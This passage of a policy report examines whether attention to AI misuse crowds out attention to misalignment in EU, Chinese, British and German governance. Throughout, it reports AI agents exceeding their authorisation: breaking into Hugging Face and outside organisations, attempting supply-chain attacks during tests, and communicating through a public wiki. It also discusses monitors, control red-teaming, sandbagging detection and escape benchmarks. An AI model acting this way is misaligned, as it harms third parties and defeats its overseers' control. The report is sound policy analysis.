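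Few people are available to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts the safety team at 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 that the code's chairs recommended.

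Crowding out would be most likely in a team this small. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible starting point for enforcement. She also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. No published figures show how the team divides its time among these risks, so the concern is plausible but untested.

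Access to models has been another difficulty, because the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill until August. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in the spring, it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). ENISA will presumably concentrate on hacking, so its access might help the AI Office's work on loss of control only if the agency's staff also look for unintended behaviour or share what they find.

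### What the Commission has asked companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright.

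Most of these questions are useful against both misuse and misalignment, and the one about theft covers both explicitly. The Commission's public statements also gave misalignment some prominence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, and in it officials mention recent public concern about AI acting outside human control.

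Enforcement then focused more on misalignment as more incidents came to light. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before confirming it publicly, while the Act requires reports without undue delay. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

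On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems.

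Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes these cases as an investigation. One concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and the other an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. The AI Office's questions include whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

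The Commission's first publicly known investigation of a frontier developer's safety practices is therefore about misalignment. If attention to misuse crowded out misalignment, we would expect the opposite, although both cases involved hacking, which may have made them easier to take up. A request for information is also the mildest of the AI Office's three powers.

### The exemption for research

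The investigation may fail for a reason unrelated to attention. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. This argument is strongest for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

The Commission has arguments on its side. Under the same article, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is acting in the real world. Article 55 also requires companies to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. And the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it offers little protection for tests of models that customers can already use.

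But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition poorly. The duty in Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines to exclude models used for research before release. The code commits signatories to manage risks throughout development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The lawyers' reading looks stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory than for one that its developer already sells or is about to sell.

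The exemption is worded neutrally, but it weakens protection against misalignment much more than protection against misuse, because misuse mostly begins after release. EU legislators could fix this by limiting the exemption to tests that stay inside the environment built for them. The American AI Kill Switch Act needs the same change.

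## Uncontrollable AI in China's safety governance frameworks

China's cybersecurity standards committee has warned since 2024 that AI might one day try to take control from humans, and has twice expanded its nonbinding advice on the subject. China's enforceable AI rules deal mainly with political content, fake media and the treatment of users, and do little about models that escape control. But they do equally little about AI that helps people build biological weapons, so China is a poor example of misuse crowding out misalignment.

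### Version 1.0 and the last item on the list

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024 with an official English text, divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the last entry, listed under ethical risks after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans".

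Misuse has several entries under three other headings. The table shows the technical measures that TC260 assigns to each risk at the end of the document.

| Risk | Heading | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Ethical risks | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure |
| Help with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons | Real-world risks | Remove features open to abuse; keep services within a preset scope; trace end use |
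| Terrorism, drugs, gambling and other crime | Real-world risks | Same as for weapons |
| Cyberattacks, including phishing | Cyberspace risks | Protect the model against tampering |
| Fake images and voices that pass identity checks | Cyberspace risks | Same as for cyberattacks |
| Propaganda and fake news ("cognitive warfare") | Cognitive risks | Identify untruthful outputs; prevent abusive profiling of users; develop better tests for AI-generated content |

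The most suitable measures are those for weapons and propaganda. TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. The measure for uncontrollable AI is much weaker because it applies only after a system is deployed in an important sector, so it would not help against a model that copied itself out of its developer's laboratory.

The measures for cyberattacks and fraud are no better, though. Protecting a model against tampering doesn't stop criminals from using the unmodified model. If TC260 had simply favoured misuse, its measures against hacking would be better. It seems instead to have given practical advice where there was an obvious remedy, such as filtering training data, and to have improvised elsewhere.

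Some of the general advice would help against misalignment too. TC260 asks developers for "reliable alignment algorithms" and wants users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human decision-making. It also proposes a register of AI systems above an unspecified level of computing and reasoning capacity, with safety protections from the research stage onwards.

### What changed in version 2.0

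TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. The new version added a third category, for wider effects on society such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and five grades of risk from low to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

TC260's warning about AI seizing control changed little between versions of its framework. In the later version, quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), TC260 says a sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be excluded" and lists nearly the same abilities as before. The larger change was a new governing principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Carnegie Endowment analysts Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that, under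 the accompanying measures, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages and systems should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260 expanded its treatment of misuse at the same time. It warned that extremists might use models that can look up information to learn how to make weapons, and that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It calls the weapons risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", according to Sheehan and Singer. That is misuse by any ordinary definition, so anyone who measures attention to misalignment by searching the text for "loss of control" will count some misuse too.

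Attention to misuse and to uncontrollable AI therefore grew together, which is more consistent with the two reinforcing each other than with one crowding out the other. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an official commentary on version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer report that he grouped AI-designed weapons and uncontrollable AI behaviour together as existential risks that had now entered policy.

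The measures still have gaps. A stop button works only on a system that its operator is still running, and many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. TC260's only recommendation for dealing with the spread of flaws from open models was stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The grading system rates AI on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Like companies' capability thresholds, it doesn't cover what the AI tends to do.

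### Agents in the 2026 guidance

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, keeps the principle on loss of control. Its preface warns about automated cyberattacks, then self-improving models, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human foresight and control. Version 1.0 described this as a danger "in the future", but the new preface says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development.

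The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up 14 of the English text's roughly 82 pages. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed by CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called agents the focus of version 3.0 because their online actions can now cause harm in the physical world.

An agent can cause harm because a criminal hijacked it or because it exceeded its instructions, and advice on agents may cover either. TC260 had earlier published a 90-page study of agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes the study as mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It finds only "some concern" about loss of human control, based on the study's proposals to limit agents'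 autonomy and let people intervene. This may undersell the study, because what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face can fairly be described as unauthorised use of tools, and rules against that would be useful even if their drafters never thought about AI taking power.

TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 list "Control Remains with Humans" among nine principles and call for service providers to have emergency intervention mechanisms, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). These guidelines are also voluntary, and they focus more on applications than on the underlying models.

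### What the binding rules cover

Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public must follow the main enforceable rules on algorithms, generated content and labelling.

| Rules | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; no unfair price discrimination; register algorithms that can sway public opinion |
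| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Label realistic synthetic media; verify users' identities; no fake news |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | No content that threatens state power or national unity; security assessments for services that can sway public opinion |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content |

Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary drivers. The rules address some misuse. Labels and identity checks make fraud with faked voices harder, and the generative AI measures require providers to act against users who break the law. But none of the four limits a model's ability to help with a bioweapon or requires a test for deception or self-replication.

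The generative AI measures also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. As with the EU's research exemption, this matters more for misalignment than for misuse. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could begin in a Chinese laboratory without violating these measures, though China's general laws on cybersecurity and computer crime might still apply.

Newer legislation has not closed the gap. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for AI developers. The newsletter also found that China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks. Even these standards may be hard to enforce. The introduction to CSET's translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial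 Intelligence Services* (2025) expresses doubt that the stricter requirements will hold up when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

The framework still matters to companies. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. A developer that ignored the advice on loss of control would not break any rule, but it might have to explain its decision to the regulator.

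### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most systematic Chinese treatment of both risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk that nobody should accept. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that proposed the yellow line, recommends only basic testing for models below it and stricter safety procedures for models above it.

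*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these levels to leading models in seven areas. Three are mostly about misuse: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. The other four are about a model's own conduct: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. These results are from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

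Unlike OpenAI's framework, this one has separate levels for misalignment. The levels show that researchers close to the Chinese state were willing to put misalignment on the same scale as weapons and hacking, although they don't solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

Concordia has since tracked how models perform, and AI Safety in China ran its report for early 2026 under the headline "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Developers may be putting more effort into preventing misuse, or they may know better how to train a model to refuse a request than how to stop it from deceiving people. In November 2026, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a framework specifically for models with public weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Z.AI makes the GLM models, one of which Hugging Face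 used to investigate the July break-in.

### "Always under human control"

Xi Jinping raised human control of AI with Trump twice in the autumn of 2026. In its account of their September talks, China mentioned human control alongside misuse, saying the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked both countries to address AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China repeated the phrase "always under human control" in its account of the November talks (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

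"Control" could mean that developers can correct a model and shut it down, that people command weapons, or that the state decides what information reaches the public.

The American account of the Trump-Xi talks focuses on military AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both leaders agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The pledge would extend a 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*). It does little about misalignment, because an officer could personally approve every strike and still be relying on a model that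 had concealed something about the targets.

Chinese documents give more support to the technical meaning. Only two months earlier, version 3.0 had raised the possibility of AI development outrunning human control, and version 2.0 asked for ways to stop a system in an emergency. But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine that no longer follows set rules or human wishes, which is close to misalignment, and people losing the ability to manage the machine.

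A message to Washington about uncontrollable AI is unlikely to refer to control of information, but that control matters within China. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. That gives the party its own reason to worry about misalignment. This worry could also lead officials to check the wrong thing, because a chatbot that always follows the party line might still break into a server when given tools.

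### Agenda or vocabulary

There are grounds to doubt how much the language of control means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the common belief among Western researchers that Chinese views of AI safety are converging with their own. Slogans are especially weak evidence of concern about loss of control. AI Safety in China read the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as a sign of such concern, but Chinese officials have long applied this phrase to technology in general, often to mean that the country shouldn't depend on foreign suppliers.

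In the frameworks, TC260 raised loss of control from the last item on a list to a governing principle and attached some measures to it, even though a state that sees AI as a security matter might be expected to drop any risk without an enemy behind it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from May 2026, said the Chinese government had raised AI safety, including both misuse and control, for discussion but had not made up its mind. That seems right for misalignment. Officials have made it a subject for study and advice but have not yet decided to make developers do much about it.

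One reason for the delay is that a major state-affiliated think tank considered loss of control of AGI unlikely in the near term. It acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. This is independent neglect, since the think tank based the ranking on likelihood and didn't argue that misuse should come first. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so it wasn't satisfied with the state of misuse policy either.

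China can turn advice into requirements quickly when it wants to. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and labelling standards took effect within about a year of the framework's release. At the same speed, TC260's 2026 advice on agents would become a formal standard by autumn 2027. Labelling was an easier case, though, because earlier rules already required it and it helps the government control information.

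## National security framing in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany both treat the risks of advanced AI as a matter of national security, but they differ in how much attention they give misalignment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published far more on misaligned models since ministers put "Security" in its name in 2025. Germany's decision to found its own institute in 2026 was mainly about hacking, and Germany has not settled whether the institute will work on loss of control. The difference probably depends more on who does the work at each institute than on the word "security".

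### Displacement and absorption

Securitisation is political scientists' term for treating an issue as a security threat, which changes who handles it and how. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that this happens when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts emergency measures in response. The book has a chapter on the environment, so the threat doesn't have to be a human enemy. The theory therefore leaves open how a government will handle misalignment once it treats AI as a security issue.

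One possibility is that a national security framing pushes misalignment out of policy. Agencies that deal with spies, terrorists and criminals may look for a hostile person behind every danger. They may also keep their findings secret, so outside researchers can't check them. And if they see AI as an asset against rivals, they have a reason to play down its faults.

The opposite possibility is absorption, in which governments come to treat misalignment as a security issue. A system that acts against its operators is itself a security threat, so misalignment may gain the money and authority that governments reserve for security. Displacement is a form of crowding out and absorption is a form of complementarity, but both terms here refer to the effects of a frame, which can outlast any particular scare about misuse. Absorption could also be partial, if officials addressed the risk of models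 breaking into networks but ignored the risk of models quietly falsifying research.

### Loss of control in two security texts

Security writers had included misalignment among their concerns by early 2025. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The paper lists five problems: decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency of their own, and instability between states. It lists misuse by non-experts and systems that act for themselves as separate problems, so neither displaced the other.

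*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise lists loss of control as a threat alongside rival states and terrorists. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Loss of control is part of their reasoning, because a state has grounds to stop a rival that would fail to control its system as well as one that would use it to dominate others.

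The remedies in *Superintelligence Strategy* are less balanced than its list of threats. Deterrence, keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists, and national competitiveness are mostly measures against other people. A government could carry out much of this programme without getting any better at telling whether its own models were misaligned. Hendrycks was a safety researcher before he wrote about deterrence, so the paper is partly a case of safety researchers adopting the language of security. That is weaker evidence for absorption than security officials taking up misalignment would be.

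The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) provides somewhat better evidence. Six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) stressed that no human had directed the intrusion and that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to control them. But because the models had hacked a company, partial absorption would also predict this reaction.

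### What Britain announced in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human offender. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

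Some observers expected security to displace other AI concerns. In *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, Computing took the announcement to mean that the institute would turn from bias, free speech and the risks of AI to cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute was more worried about AI as a defence asset. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence.

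Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), added risks from the models themselves, which it said Britain "cannot afford to ignore". But it called them "the risks of tomorrow" and put them after a list of crimes and attacks that the institute was already working on. Someone who read only these two texts could reasonably have predicted that misuse would displace misalignment in policy.

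### What AISI has done since

That prediction would have been wrong, because less than four weeks after the renaming AISI published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. It published a full research agenda in May.

The AI Security Institute's blog posts give a rough measure of its interests. The blog published 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming, and only one of their summaries mentions loss of control or misalignment. It published 72 from the renaming to 26 October 2026. Judging by titles and summaries, about 17 of these are mainly about misaligned models, loss of control or ways of controlling AI agents. Between 15 and 21 are mainly about misuse, depending on how one classifies subjects such as data poisoning and models with public weights. Misalignment's share of the posts therefore rose from 4% to about 24%, about the same as misuse's.

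A blog post can represent a week's work or a year's, so these figures don't show how AISI divides its staff. The rise might also have happened under the old name, because models became more capable and researchers had more misbehaviour to study. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to misuse displaced work on misalignment. It also wasn't only a reaction to the summer's incidents, because 14 of the 17 posts appeared before AISI discovered its own.

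AISI's choice of tests is better evidence than the number of posts. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) presented alignment evaluations of three Claude models. The institute called such tests nascent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A model could do this without a hostile person or a break-in at another company. An agency that only looked for attackers would have little reason to study such sabotage, so this work counts against both displacement and partial absorption.

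Other projects deal with what a misaligned model would need to escape. AISI has built benchmarks for a model's ability to copy itself and to break out of the isolated environments where researchers run it. It has also compared ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose, and a "control red team" tests the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

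The July 2026 incident in which agents acted against real people during an AISI evaluation arose from work on misuse. The institute was testing whether models could help with cyberattacks, and it ran them with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July.

AISI said that harm can arise from agents acting beyond their authorised scope as well as from deliberate misuse, according to a summary of its statement in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI investigated the case as both a cybersecurity and an alignment issue.

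UK AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests live, and reassessing how it designs them. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped contain agents that nobody had told to attack, which is what absorption predicts. The pause also shows that misuse and misalignment can compete for the same staff, although here a misalignment incident delayed misuse testing, while the usual complaint is that misuse crowds out misalignment.

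AISI continued to focus on misalignment through the autumn. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published its inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the July test. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that AI agents were becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected. In the accompanying post, AISI wrote that "Alignment is not solved" and called monitorability a priority research area.

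There is little sign that AISI has gone easy on AI companies because the government sees AI as an asset. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services, but AISI later reported publicly that Anthropic's model had attacked real people. AISI has also been open about its own failure. Outsiders can't tell what it keeps secret, so the evidence on secrecy is incomplete.

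### How much authority and money came with the new name

AISI has gained some influence but no power to compel anyone. In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will play a key role in this and warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It adds that AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Full securitisation, as Buzan and his colleagues define it, would bring emergency measures, and Britain's approach falls well short of that.

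AISI has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and higher salaries than the rest of the civil service, but it doesn't appear to publish a breakdown of its budget or staff by type of risk. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists both cooperation with the NCSC and defence scientists and a fund for alignment research. That fund had £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026. None of this shows that the security label brought in extra money for work on misalignment.

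A simpler explanation is that AISI's researchers kept doing work they already thought important. By February 2024 the institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and six months before the renaming it announced a project on safety cases for loss of control. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the renaming, still describes its subject as "AI safety and security research". The British case is therefore strong evidence against displacement but only moderate evidence for absorption, and most of the evidence for absorption comes from the response to the July incident.

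### Germany's decision about cybersecurity

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity.

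The immediate worry was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted experts who could quickly test models like it. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, cites the same model as evidence that the government lacked an adequate picture of what frontier AI could do. Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes in May 2024 but took two years to found one, and alarm about hacking probably triggered the decision.

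For now the institute is "virtual" and relies on existing capacity at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, covers "security". The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which has a central role in enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany, covers "safety". The government announced on 31 August that this first phase would be in Berlin. invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) adds that the digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly.

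The division between the agencies leaves room for misalignment, which would most naturally fall under safety. heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) quotes the institute's motto, "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" ("AI must remain controllable"). The motto doesn't make anyone responsible for testing for deception, and the institute's name doesn't show whether its focus is safety or security, because the German word *Sicherheit* means both.

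The government has promised that a second phase will cover a wider range of subjects, but it hasn't fully specified them. According to Pralle and colleagues, outside proposals would extend the institute's work to CBRN weapons and loss of control, much like AISI's. But Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* describes a debate mostly about other subjects. Bitkom wants a narrow research mandate on threats to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. Either version could include misalignment without making it a priority.

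### Staff, access and mandate

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Security decision | Renamed in February 2025 | Founded in June 2026 |
| Main examples or stated purpose | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Effects of advanced models on cybersecurity |
| Who does the work | Researchers recruited for the institute | Initially the BSI and the BNetzA |
| Loss of control in its plans | Named in March 2025 | Named in outside proposals; official scope unsettled |
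| Annual funding | £66 million | Proposals from €60 million to at least €75 million |
| What the evidence favours | Absorption, moderately | Displacement, weakly |

The German evidence is weak because the institute is only a few months old and had no predecessor whose work on misalignment it could displace. AISI's blog also said almost nothing about loss of control at first. If the Mythos scare did speed up the German institute's founding, it helped give Germany a body that could take up misalignment later.

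Whether an institute studies misalignment seems to depend more on its staff than on the wording of its mandate. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes a mission to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission would allow the institute either to study misalignment or to ignore it, and its researchers chose to study it. In the United States, by contrast, the renamed testing centre dropped autonomy from its public list of risks. An explicit reference to loss of control matters more when a new institute borrows its staff from a cybersecurity agency and a regulator, because those staff are less likely to add the subject on their own.

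This makes the institute's legal form, which Germany has not yet settled, more important than it looks. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, modeled on Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. With the right legal exemptions, such a company could pay more than the civil service and compete for alignment specialists. If the institute pays ordinary public salaries, it may have to keep relying on staff from the two agencies.

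Access to models is a related problem. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may withhold confidential information from an institute tied to the BNetzA, fearing the agency will use it to ask the European Commission to act against them. This would probably hurt misalignment work most, because testers need training records and unreleased models more to judge a model's propensities than to measure its hacking skills. Pralle and colleagues therefore recommend that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies. Until Germany has its own testers and access, it will depend heavily on what foreign partners choose to share. Britain, which signed a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany in June, could at least share its alignment tests.

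## Which public bodies are responsible for misalignment

Neither the United States nor Britain has a public body with both the job of preventing loss of control over AI and the legal power to do it. The EU's AI Office comes closest, and California has given part of the role to its emergency services office. Attention to misuse explains little of this gap. Police forces, weapons laws and cybersecurity agencies existed before advanced AI and could cover its misuse, but no older agency dealt with software that acts against its own developer.

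### Why misalignment may be an orphan risk

Most familiar risks are the responsibility of a public body with the mandate, staff and powers to deal with them. When a criminal uses AI to steal money, it is still theft, so the police can take the case without anyone first deciding who is in charge of AI. The same is true when a terrorist uses AI to attack with a pathogen or a gang uses it to break into a hospital's network.

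Misalignment can start earlier than misuse, because a model may learn to deceive its testers during training, on its developer's computers. At that stage there is no victim or offender, so the police have nothing to investigate, and product regulators usually wait until a product reaches the market.

The table shows which public bodies are responsible for four kinds of misuse and for loss of control. Each entry begins with whether the body can act before harm occurs.

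| Risk | United States | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes. FBI and federal prosecutors: making or holding a weapon is a crime | Yes. National police: EU law makes states outlaw terrorists' work on such weapons | Yes. Police: making or holding a weapon is a crime | Yes. Police and district attorneys: holding a weapon of mass destruction is a crime |
| Cyberattacks | Partly. The FBI pursues attempted hacking; CISA mostly advises companies | Yes. National authorities enforce security rules for essential services | Yes. Sector regulators enforce similar rules; the National Crime Agency pursues hackers | Partly. Prosecutors charge hackers; Cal OES coordinates defence |
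| Fraud | Yes. Prosecutors can charge schemes that fail; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues to stop deceptive practices | Yes. Police pursue attempts; consumer authorities order traders to stop | Yes. Police and the Serious Fraud Office: lying for gain is a crime even if nobody loses money | Yes. The Attorney General sues to stop deceptive practices |
| Deepfakes | Rarely. Prosecutors can charge threats to publish intimate images; the FTC acts after publication | Partly. The Commission and national authorities enforce labelling and platform rules | Partly. Making an intimate deepfake without consent is a crime; Ofcom can fine platforms | Partly. The Attorney General enforces a law on labelling tools |
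| Loss of control | Only by agreement. CAISI tests models that companies hand over | Yes, for models on the market. The AI Office can order a withdrawal | Only by agreement. AISI cannot compel developers | Partly. Cal OES receives reports; the Attorney General seeks fines; SB 53 lets neither stop a model |

The last row is clearly the weakest, but the first row looks stronger than it is because it describes powers over offenders. The FBI can arrest someone who is growing anthrax, but no federal agency can make an AI company check whether its model would help such a person. So no public body in the United States is responsible for misuse either while the danger is still inside a developer's systems.

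Congress has not settled on a department either. As Stix and colleagues note, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The AI Kill Switch Act names Homeland Security, and the three main proposals of December 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

### How intimate deepfakes got a law and an enforcer

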